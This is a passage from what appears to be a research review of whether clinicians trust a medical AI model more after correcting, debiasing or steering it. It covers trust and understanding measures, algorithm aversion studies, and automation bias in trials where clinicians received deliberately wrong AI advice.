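Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboards (p = .85). There was no earlier score to compare it with, so the study cannot show whether trust rose during the task. It could have risen or fallen in all three groups.

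There was no difference in trust between the groups, even though participants who saw both kinds of explanation improved the model much more often than the other two groups did. If improving a model strongly increased trust, this group should have trusted it more. But these participants also found the task more demanding, which could have offset some of the gain in trust.

Dropouts make the comparison less reliable. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who left questions unanswered or did not complete the tasks. That left 25, 27 and 18 people in the three groups. If the groups were about equal at the start, the group given both kinds of explanation lost around 13 of its 31 members, far more than the others. People who gave up on this version, the most demanding of the three, may have trusted it less, and their scores are missing.

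The trust scores do not support the claim in *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023) that the combined dashboard was the most effective at fostering trust.

The researchers also interviewed 30 other health workers who had tried the system. Twelve made comments suggesting that being able to change the data improved their understanding and trust. One said, "I trust the system better now as there are no extreme values", after removing those values. These comments cannot show how common or how large the effect is, because the researchers took no trust scores before and after the interviews.

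Bhattacharya and colleagues planned a randomised controlled study of how changing the data affects trust. The later steering experiment was randomised, but it compared two ways of changing the data and had no group that left the data unchanged.

### Other clinicians who corrected an AI

No other study from 2025 or 2026, including studies of language models, appears to have measured clinicians' trust both before and after they corrected a model.

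The paper closest to this question is *MEDebiaser* (2025), which presents a tool for correcting models that label medical images. Such models can do poorly on rare conditions, or confuse conditions that often appear together. The tool shows a heatmap of the areas that influenced each prediction. If the model relied on the wrong part of an image, the doctor outlines the right part, and the software retrains the model to give more weight to such areas.

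Six ear, nose and throat doctors, each paired with an engineer, used the tool on images from inside the ear. The engineers did not operate it. The doctors completed three to five rounds of corrections. All 12 people answered a questionnaire about bias, ease of use, communication and workload afterwards, but not beforehand. It included no questions about trust.

The doctors rated the model's improvement in handling rare conditions at 5.67 out of 7, while the engineers rated it at 4.83. Two engineers pointed out that the measured gains were small because the doctors had corrected few images. People who correct a model may therefore see more improvement in it than people who only watch do. But six doctors and six engineers are too few to establish this, and the two professions may judge models differently.

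Before designing the tool, the researchers held a group discussion with five other physicians and four engineers. Three of the physicians said their trust in AI had declined while they worked with engineers on AI projects. One of them could spot a model's errors but had no way to fix them, and said, "This really hurts my trust in the system." That is a reason to expect trust to rise when doctors can correct a model, but it comes from one person describing past projects.

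In studies of language models, clinicians have been able to respond to the output but not change the model. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions from patients about cataract surgery. The ophthalmologists either wrote an answer from scratch, edited a language model's draft, or told the model how to revise its draft. Their edits improved individual answers but didn't stop the model from making the same mistake for the next patient. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians could only accept or reject the model's advice.

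*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a fairly high average trust score of 5.18 out of 7 from 16 clinicians who could explore the reasons behind an AI's predictions. The clinicians did not correct the model, and the paper gives only a single trust score, so it does not show whether trust rises after clinicians help to debias a model.

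*From Attribution to Action* (2026) compares what eight people said about trust before and after they could steer a model by directly adjusting what influenced its predictions. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. The study did not measure trust with a scale, and everyone tried steering last, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the change to steering alone.

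### Why the debiasing and steering results might differ

Trust rose significantly in the debiasing experiment but not in the steering experiment. The difference in results may be smaller than this suggests, because trust also rose slightly in both steering groups and the confidence interval for the debiasing result includes very small rises. The experiments also differed in several ways that could have affected trust.

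One of the most important differences between the two experiments is when participants first rated their trust. In the debiasing experiment, they had only watched videos by then. In the steering experiment, they had the dashboard and their steering tool open while they answered, and they also had to answer questions about how the system worked. Participants in the steering experiment could therefore have already gained much of their familiarity with the software before the first score. If familiarity raises trust, this difference alone could make trust rise more in the debiasing experiment, even if correcting the data had no effect in either.

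The videos also differed. Only the debiasing participants are known to have watched an explanation of representation bias and its effects just before the first questionnaire. Like familiarity, this could have made the later rise in trust larger even if the debiasing itself did not increase trust.

Differences between the tasks could also explain the results. Debiasing participants had three times as much time and, unlike steering participants, could correct individual artificial patients. Reviewing patient records is closer to a clinician's normal work and may be a more convincing reason to trust the data. Steering participants also saw many of their attempts fail, which made some of them sceptical. Debiasing participants may have had failed attempts too, but the paper reports only the final accuracy of their models.

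Age is a less likely explanation because most participants in both experiments were young. In the debiasing experiment, 27 of the 35 participants were 35 or under, and in the steering experiment, 60 of the 74 were in their twenties. Their credentials don't explain much either, since both experiments recruited through Prolific. But the steering experiment included people still in training, who might have reacted like the least experienced debiasing participants. Readers can't check this because the steering paper does not report trust by experience.

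A general wish to please the researchers also doesn't easily explain the difference. Participants in both experiments were paid volunteers from the same website who answered trust questions before and after trying to improve a diabetes model. If wanting to please were enough to raise trust scores by a standardised 0.42, the steering groups' scores would probably have risen by a similar amount.

The most serious problems are the timing of the first questionnaire and the content of the videos, because either could produce a rise in trust unrelated to debiasing. Trust rose mainly among the most experienced clinicians, which is harder to explain this way because everyone saw the same videos and used the same tool. But clinicians with different experience may also respond differently to videos and unfamiliar software. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that debiasing itself makes clinicians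 trust a model more, though it is a good reason to run a controlled study.

| | Debiasing experiment | Steering experiment | *EXMOS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | April 2025 | October 2025 | May 2024 |
| **Participants** | 35 physicians, nurses and other health workers | 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and others, some in training | 70 nurses, paramedics, assistants and trainees |
| **Recruitment** | Prolific, with a screening questionnaire on diabetes; licences not checked by the researchers | Prolific; participants reported their own knowledge of the variables | Volunteers from the University of Maribor's health faculty |
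| **Age** | 27 of 35 aged 35 or under | 60 of 74 aged 20 to 29 | 63 of 70 aged 18 to 29 |
| **Task** | Generate and correct artificial records to reduce bias | Edit training data to raise accuracy | Edit training data to raise accuracy |
| **Time limit** | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Trust questionnaire** | Adapted Trust in Automation Scale | Trust in Automation Scale | Cahour and Forzy's items |
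| **First trust score** | After the videos, before using the tool | After the videos, with the tool open | None |
| **Groups compared** | None | Manual and automated steering, assigned at random | Three dashboards, assigned at random |
| **Group that left the data alone** | No | No | No |
| **Trust result** | Rose about 2 points (two-sided p about .019) | No significant change (p = .79 manual, .40 automated) or difference between groups (p = .896) | No significant difference between dashboards (p = .85) |

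## Why might correcting a model raise trust or lower it?

Experiments with clinicians have not settled whether correcting a model changes their trust in it, but experiments with other people suggest reasons why trust might rise or fall. People may be more willing to accept an imperfect model if they have some control over it. They may also trust a system more if it responds to their input and less if it doesn't. But correcting a system's errors may make those errors easier to remember, which could lower trust.

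None of these experiments specifically recruited clinicians. Most participants were paid online volunteers or students who did tasks such as predicting exam results or finding faces in photographs, and a mistake cost them a small bonus at most.

### Control over an imperfect model

People often reject a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In their five studies, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. This is a problem for debiasing because a clinician who agrees to correct a model learns at the start that it has faults.

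The same researchers then looked for a remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict their rank on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions. A statistical model was available, and the researchers told everyone that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

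Among participants who could not change the model's predictions, only 32% chose them over their own. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far participants could adjust the model's predictions. The share who chose to use the model was 71% when they could move its predictions by either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by only 2. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome but care much less about how much they have.

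*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found the same result in a different task, in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day.

| Experiment | Chose the model when they could not adjust it | Chose the model when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam results, laboratory | 32% | 73% to 76% |
| Exam results, online | 47% | 68% to 71% |
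| Bicycle rentals, online | 51% | 74% |

These figures measure reliance, which can change without trust changing. In the first two exam experiments, the researchers found no interesting differences between the groups in their confidence in the model, although the groups made very different choices. Someone who expects the model to make mistakes may accept it because she can step in when it does.

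A third exam experiment, with 818 people, comes closer to measuring trust. Half the participants had to use the model's first ten predictions unchanged, while the rest could adjust them. Afterwards, those who could adjust them had more confidence in the model relative to themselves than the others did. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of the others. But the group that could not adjust the model made no predictions of its own in the first round, so its members never found out how inaccurate theirs would have been. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated that group's preference for its own judgment.

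Letting people adjust a model's recommendations can also increase their use of it without improving the decisions. In a 292-person experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), the option to adjust recommendations raised the preference for an algorithm over an equally accurate person by 7 percentage points. Participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations than more accurate ones.

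Doctors normally have this kind of control over decision support tools already, because they can overrule the advice. Debiasing gives them influence over how the developers build the model, and the evidence that this helps is mixed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared control over a model's predictions with control over its training. Letting people choose the learning algorithm reduced their aversion to the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving people control over both training and predictions worked no better than either alone. Changing the inputs resembles manual steering, in which clinicians choose the variables a model uses. Neither choosing the algorithm nor changing the inputs resembles generating and correcting patient records, so the study provides little evidence about debiasing itself.

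The debiasing tool also showed clinicians a lot of information about the data and the model, which might have raised trust even without any editing. The bicycle experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Half the participants saw charts of how the model used each variable. Among participants who could choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the charts used it, compared with 60% of those who didn't (p = .72). However, the charts were shown only once, before participants knew they would have to choose.

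### Being heard and being ignored

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) draws on research on human groups. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995) found that team members trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input, and Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996) found a similar effect for decision procedures. In both studies, trust fell when decision-makers ignored people's input. Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to react to software in the same way, trusting it more if it improved after their corrections and less if it did not.

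They tested this on 153 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers had drawn boxes by hand to mark human faces in the photographs, but presented the boxes as the work of an AI. Eighteen photographs contained errors. Some boxes surrounded objects that were not faces, and some faces had no box.

About half the participants corrected the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end. In both groups, the researchers preset the system's accuracy to rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stay at 80%, or fall from 90% to 70%,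 regardless of any corrections.

At the end, participants rated three statements adapted from Madsen and Gregor's scale: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. People who had corrected the boxes reported about 0.45 standard deviations less trust (p < .01). They also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy, although everyone had seen the same number of errors.

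The researchers expected the effect of correcting the system on trust to depend on whether the system improved, but they found no sign of this. Participants who saw accuracy rise said the system had changed for the better, and those who had also made corrections agreed more strongly that it used their input correctly than people who saw no change. But participants who saw the improvement did not trust the system significantly more. With only about 25 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in trust from seeing the system improve.

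The study also could not show why trust was lower. The people who made corrections had done extra work on the errors and had heard that the system was learning from them. Either could have affected their ratings. A person who expects a system to learn may judge its remaining errors more harshly.

### Errors that are easy to remember

Honeycutt and colleagues suggested that correcting errors had made them more memorable. Suppose approving a photograph takes 3 seconds and fixing one takes 10. Someone who approves 72 photographs and fixes 18 spends 180 of 396 seconds, or 45% of the time, on errors, although only 20% of the photographs have them. Someone who only marks each photograph as right or wrong, at 3 seconds each, spends 20% of the time on errors. The first person could easily overestimate how often the system is wrong.

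This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing a result they had not predicted, and they did not test what participants remembered. They also raise a simpler possibility, that participants found the corrections annoying and rated the system lower as a result.

### Three experiments with a system that never changed

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) reported three follow-up experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. Accuracy was 80% in every round of all three.

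The first, with 107 people, used the face-detection task again and separated two things the 2020 experiment had combined. Participants either corrected the boxes or only marked photographs as right or wrong. In both cases, the researchers told some participants that the system would update from their answers and others that it would not. The data for two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so this is only partly a new test.

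Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. This counts against the idea that people trust a system more when it uses their feedback. However, the deception was only moderately convincing, as participants gave an average answer of 4.71 out of 7, not far above neutral, when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly.

Correcting the boxes had no significant effect on trust either. But the paper's abstract says that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". That describes the 2020 result, since accuracy did not vary in any of the new experiments. The new result doesn't rule out an effect on trust. If correcting the boxes lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would have only a little over a 60% chance of detecting it.

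The evidence on perceived accuracy is borderline. People who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy, but the difference just missed significance (the paper reports p = .050, but its test statistic implies about .057). They were also more likely to say that the system had got worse, and that difference was just significant.

The second and third experiments replaced the photographs with passages from history and computer science textbooks. A simple program classified each passage by subject and listed the five words that had most influenced its decision. One group only reviewed these results, another corrected the classification and rated the words, and a third also replaced the words with ones they thought more relevant. Each passage had a correct subject, but people could reasonably disagree about which five words best indicated it. The second experiment had 144 participants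 from Mechanical Turk, and the third had 94 students from a university computing department.

| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of correcting on trust | Perceived accuracy over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Faces | Lower (p < .01) | Actual accuracy varied |
| 2026, first | 107 | Faces | Not significant | Fell |
| 2026, second | 144 | Textbook passages | Not significant (p = .43) | Rose |
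| 2026, third | 94 | Textbook passages | Not significant (p = .23) | Rose |

People who looked for faces thought their system was getting worse, while people who read passages thought theirs was getting better, although neither system changed. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback people gave. A missed face is an obvious mistake, so fixing it draws attention to a fault. Choosing better words feels more like teaching the system how they think, and may also lead people to accept the system's reasoning.

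The results support this only weakly. Perceived accuracy rose even among people who corrected nothing, so choosing words did not cause the rise. The passages also came with an explanation of each decision, while the photographs did not, and this could have made the errors easier to forgive. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity while keeping the rest of the task the same.

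Part of the rise may also come from the order of the passages. In the second experiment, everyone saw them in the same order, and differences between rounds accounted for about 17% of the variation in people's estimates. In the third, the researchers rotated the order, and the figure dropped to 4.5%. Easier passages that happened to fall at the end could have inflated the 17% figure, though the students may also have differed from the online workers in other ways.

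### Does it matter when people see the errors?

If correcting errors makes them memorable, their timing might matter too. Early errors could leave a bad first impression, and late ones could be freshest in people's minds when they fill in a questionnaire. An order effect is a change in judgment that depends on the order in which people receive information. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) tested for order effects in two experiments with a total of 713 people recruited through Prolific.

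Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where an AI had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, with 359 people, the box was right in 24 of 40 photographs. Most of the errors came in the first half for one group and in the second half for another, and they were evenly spread for the rest.

The timing made almost no difference to trust. On a seven-point questionnaire about the model's accuracy and trustworthiness, the three groups averaged 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 (p = .91). The timing did have a small effect on behaviour when a photograph was hard to make out and the AI's box was wrong. In those cases, people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the AI slightly less. Their final box overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. Early errors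 therefore seem to have made people a little more careful.

In the second experiment, 354 people worked through two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the model in between. Its accuracy was 40%, 60% or 80% in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% for everyone in the second. At the end, people who had seen it improve from 40% to 60% rated it 3.38 on average, and those who had seen it decline from 80% to 60% rated it 3.34. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

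These experiments are much larger than Honeycutt and colleagues', and they make it unlikely that the order of errors has a large effect on trust. They can't show whether correcting errors lowers trust, because every participant made corrections.

### Which explanation fits clinicians who edit patient data?

Clinicians who edit patient data make both objective and subjective corrections. Removing an impossible value, such as a diastolic blood pressure of zero, is objective, like deleting a box drawn around a tree. Deciding whether a thin patient could plausibly have very high blood pressure, or how many patients under 30 the training data should include, requires judgment. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right about subjectivity, removing impossible values should harm a clinician's view of the system more than deciding which patients to add, but no experiment has compared the two.

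It also matters which program made the errors that the clinician corrects. In the face-detection experiments, people fixed the system's own answers, whereas clinicians in the debiasing experiment mostly fixed artificial records produced by a separate program, CTGAN. A nurse who deletes 30 absurd records may conclude that the record generator is poor without thinking any less of the diabetes model. She may even trust the model more, because she knows that those records never reached it. Doctors who correct a model's own reading of an image, as in *MEDebiaser*, are much more like the face-detection participants.

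The idea that memorable errors lower trust also fits poorly with the results among clinicians. Trust rose most among those with over five years' experience with diabetes patients. Experienced clinicians are probably better at spotting implausible records, so by this explanation they should have had more errors to remember and lost more trust.

In the steering experiment, manual steering gave clinicians much more control than automated steering, but trust changed by about the same amount in both groups. This is consistent with a little control being nearly as good as a lot, as it was when people could adjust exam predictions by 2 or 10 percentiles. But clinicians had some control in both the steering and the debiasing experiments, so control alone does not explain why trust rose significantly in only one of them.

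The debiasing experiment gives some support to the idea that people trust a system that responds to them. Its tool retrained the model on the participants' records, whereas the systems in the face and textbook experiments only appeared to learn. Clinicians who achieved better representation also tended to report more trust. But the 2020 participants whose system became more accurate after their corrections did not trust it significantly more, and in the steering experiment the link between the final model's accuracy and trust was weak. The results may differ because of how people learned about the improvement. The face-detection participants had to infer it from a falling number of mistakes, while the debiasing tool displayed it as a score.

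Researchers could test whether the score alone raises trust by having all the clinicians edit records, retraining the model on the edits for only half of them, and showing everyone the same gain in accuracy. If trust rose equally in both groups, the score would be the more likely cause.

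## Can clinicians come to trust a model more than they understand it?

A clinician who watches a model's accuracy score rise may trust the model more without learning how it works. Her increased trust may be justified, because she can have good evidence that the model performs well without understanding its mechanism. But if she overestimates her understanding, she may also overestimate her ability to spot the model's mistakes.

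### Perceived and tested understanding

Researchers measure perceived understanding by asking people how well they understand something. In the debiasing experiment, Bhattacharya and colleagues used a seven-point questionnaire adapted from one by Hoffman and colleagues. Bhattacharya's team scored tested understanding, which they call objective understanding, from 0 to 5.

In the experiment on manual and automated steering, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether participants could identify the variables that drove the model's output and predict how the output would change under new conditions. A hypothetical question might describe a 45-year-old patient at low risk and ask whether a higher glucose reading or five more years of age would raise the model's estimate more. A nurse who says she understands the model very well could still answer incorrectly.

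The debiasing experiment tested understanding of representation bias, while the steering experiment tested understanding of the system. A doctor might know why a dataset needs more patients under 30 but have no idea how the model weighs glucose against age.

Perceived and tested understanding can also change separately. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites research in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their tested understanding but had no significant effect on their perceived understanding. Warren and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of explanation for a system that predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some participants were told what would have changed the result, such as drinking less, while others were told what had caused it. The first kind of explanation produced more satisfaction and trust, but both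 groups predicted the system's decisions equally well.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and answered a question about each that required knowledge of the mechanism. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain.

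Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. Later studies have found this overestimation of understanding in experts as well as novices, so medical training may not protect clinicians from it.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone. Another possible cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together.

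Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of an AI give people an illusion of understanding it. Forty people took part under supervision and another 107 were recruited online. None were recruited for medical expertise. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a prediction of whether the borrower would default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants rated their understanding of the AI lower after the researchers had tested that understanding.

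The shading came from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the variables behind it. SHAP gives each variable a simple number, but this can hide how variables combine. For example, a high body mass index might raise the diabetes model's estimate a lot for a 60-year-old and hardly at all for a 25-year-old. A doctor who had seen only the older patient's explanation might wrongly conclude that body mass index always has a large effect on the model's estimate. The dashboard in the steering experiment also used SHAP, to rank variables by their importance across the whole model.

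*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) points out that letting people explore a model interactively gives them more information but does not guarantee that they understand it. After half an hour with the debiasing tool, a clinician can name all 17 variables, read the charts and retrain the model. She might mistake this for knowing how the model reaches its predictions.

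### Whose trust rose in the debiasing experiment?

In the experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, trust rose significantly only among people who did well on the test. If debiasing made clinicians trust a model they did not understand, you might expect trust to rise among those who did badly. The standardised rises and two-sided p-values below are recalculated from the reported t-values.

| Tested understanding | People | Size of t | Standardised rise in trust | Two-sided p |
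|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (4 or 5) | 19 | 2.66 | 0.61 | .016 |
| Medium (2 or 3) | 11 | 0.27 | 0.08 | .79 |
| Low (below 2) | 5 | 0.12 | 0.05 | .91 |

This is some evidence against overtrust, but the groups are small. With five people, a true rise of one standard deviation could easily go undetected. The difference between groups may also be due to chance. If individual changes varied about equally in all three groups, comparing the 19 high scorers with the other 16 participants would give a p-value of about .12. The rise among the high scorers is also not significant after Bonferroni correction.

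The rise in trust, however, correlated at 0.58 with perceived understanding and at only 0.34 with tested understanding. Participants' trust therefore seems to have followed how well they felt they understood the model more closely than how well they actually did, as the illusion of explanatory depth would predict.

The gap between the correlations has other possible explanations. Trust and perceived understanding were both measured by questionnaire, and someone who tends to give high ratings will do so on both. A test with a maximum score of 5 is also a crude measure, which tends to weaken its correlation with other measures. And with only 35 people, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.31 to 0.77 for perceived understanding and from 0.01 to 0.61 for tested understanding.

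The p-value for the correlation of 0.34 is also wrong. The paper gives .004, but with 35 people it should be about .046. The same paragraph of the paper gives .053 for a correlation of 0.33, which is correct for 35 people. A p-value of .004 would fit 70 observations, so the researchers may have counted each participant's scores before and after debiasing as if they came from different people. If they did, the 0.34 may not describe the change in trust.

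The researchers report another impossible statistic about tested understanding, a Mann-Whitney U of 2,330.5 for the difference in representation rates between participants with high and low understanding. U cannot exceed the product of the two group sizes, which is 95 for groups of 19 and 5. Even if they had split all 35 participants into two groups, the maximum would be 306. Readers should therefore treat the results on tested understanding cautiously until the researchers correct or explain these figures.

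The researchers measured understanding only after the task, so the study can't show whether it improved. Participants who scored well might have already understood representation bias, or learned about it from the videos or while editing records. Tested understanding also correlated at 0.54 with the representation rate, so participants who understood more also tended to do better at the task. They may have trusted the system more because they understood it, because they saw good results, or both.

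One participant wrote that after retraining the model, "my understanding of representation bias has deepened." This may be true, but the experiment can't confirm it because it included no earlier test. High scorers might also trust the model too much, because a person can understand representation bias without knowing how often the model is wrong.

### Understanding can rise without trust

The steering experiment measured understanding before and after the task. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that in the manual group, clinicians' tested understanding rose significantly (p = .019) but their trust did not. The reverse pattern, a rise in trust without a rise in understanding, would suggest overtrust.

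Tested understanding did not rise significantly in the automated group (p = .093). But the difference between the groups was not significant either (p = .68), so the experiment does not show that manual steering teaches clinicians more than automated steering.

Perceived understanding rose by about 5% more in the automated group than in the manual group. If that difference is real, approving automatic corrections may make clinicians feel they understand the model better than making their own corrections does. But the paper reports U = 263 and p = .09 for this comparison, and with two groups of 37, a U of 263 would give a p-value far below .001. The value 263 also appears in the result for tested understanding in the automated group, so someone may have copied it by mistake.

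In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant difference between the three dashboards in tested understanding (p = .67) or perceived understanding (p = .85). An interview with one nurse shows how a clinician can gain confidence without understanding why a model's accuracy has changed. She said that seeing the predictions change helped to validate her own knowledge, which "makes you feel more confident," but she also said of her changes to the model, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher."

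### Wrong advice from models that predict or classify

Questionnaires cannot show whether a clinician would notice a model's mistakes, so researchers test this by giving clinicians wrong advice. Many of these researchers are looking for automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice when one's own judgment or other evidence should override it.

In a 2023 *JAMA* experiment on acute respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI advice. The clinicians worked through two cases without AI and six with it, and the AI was systematically biased in three of the six. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations of the AI's predictions.

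| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Yet they showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told the university that clinicians also have to understand the explanation.

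More recent research has also found that adding explanations to a model's predictions does little to improve clinicians' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The increase from adding explanations was not significant.

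*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* looked at confidence and trust as well as accuracy. Nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each of three stages. They worked first without the model, then with its predictions, and finally with explanations that compared parts of the image with images from the training data.

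| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average error, in days** | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| **Estimates that agreed with the model** | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| **Appropriate reliance** | Not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| **Confidence in own estimates, from 1 to 5** | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| **"I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5** | Not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's predictions significantly reduced the average error, but adding explanations made no significant difference to error, agreement, appropriate reliance or trust. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates showed a small but significant rise when explanations were added (p = .014). This could reflect an illusion of understanding, or simply practice, since everyone saw the explanations last.

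Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% after, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). In this small group, people's impressions of how much the explanations helped were fairly accurate.

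The task was also unusual because sonographers normally calculate fetal age from measurements, and these participants had no training in estimating it by eye. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so following it more closely would often have improved their estimates.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports further results from the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues. They planted errors in three of the six suggestions from the language model GPT-4o that half of their physicians could consult. After adjustment, these physicians scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

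They also chose the correct diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. If the planted errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the physicians had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but it did not reliably keep them from being misled.

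However, the trial had no group without AI. Physicians in the comparison group received correct suggestions, which may have raised their scores. Some of the 29 points could therefore come from not receiving good advice, and the rest from following bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring accuracy without AI.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion about doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The researchers randomly assigned 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians to see different explanations of an AI's diagnoses of skin conditions. Some saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images or reasons written by the language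 model GPT-4V.

Members of the public judged whether a skin mark was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. When they saw the AI's prediction with a language model's reasons for it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The language model's reasons still produced the largest overall gain (7.7 points) because the AI was right for 10 of every 12 images. Average accuracy can therefore improve even as people become more likely to follow bad advice.

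The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition from a photograph. AI advice raised their accuracy by about 21.5 points, and wrong advice made no significant difference. But without AI they identified only 11.5% of the conditions correctly. A doctor who is wrong about an image can't become less accurate by adopting a different wrong answer, so the experiment was unlikely to detect harm. The result does not show that physicians would resist wrong advice on cases they normally get right.

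Xu and colleagues also looked for "deferential" participants, who got at least one image right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. They found fewer among physicians than among medical students (p = .037). The difficulty of the task again makes this result hard to interpret. Suppose a physician ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of getting each image right. The AI was wrong on two images, and she would have a 78% chance of missing both. If she also got at least one of the other images right, she would count as deferential without having followed the AI's advice.

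MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose 8.1 points more with the prediction alone than with the language model's reasons, but this difference was not significant (p = .268). Only the heatmaps and the language model's reasons significantly raised physicians' confidence. The language model's reasons also made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which is evidence that they did not simply give physicians a false sense of understanding.

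Xu and colleagues suggest that fluent reasons give members of the public an "illusion of understanding". That is plausible, but they did not ask participants to explain the AI's reasoning and then rate their understanding again, which a test of the illusion would require.

These experiments and Choudhury and colleagues' finding that nurses and physicians accepted half of an AI's wrong recommendations give good reason to expect that clinicians will miss some of a model's errors. How many they miss probably depends on how hard the case is and how convincing the advice sounds. No published experiment appears to have tested whether clinicians become better or worse at spotting a model's errors after helping to debias it.

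### Trusting a model that agrees with you

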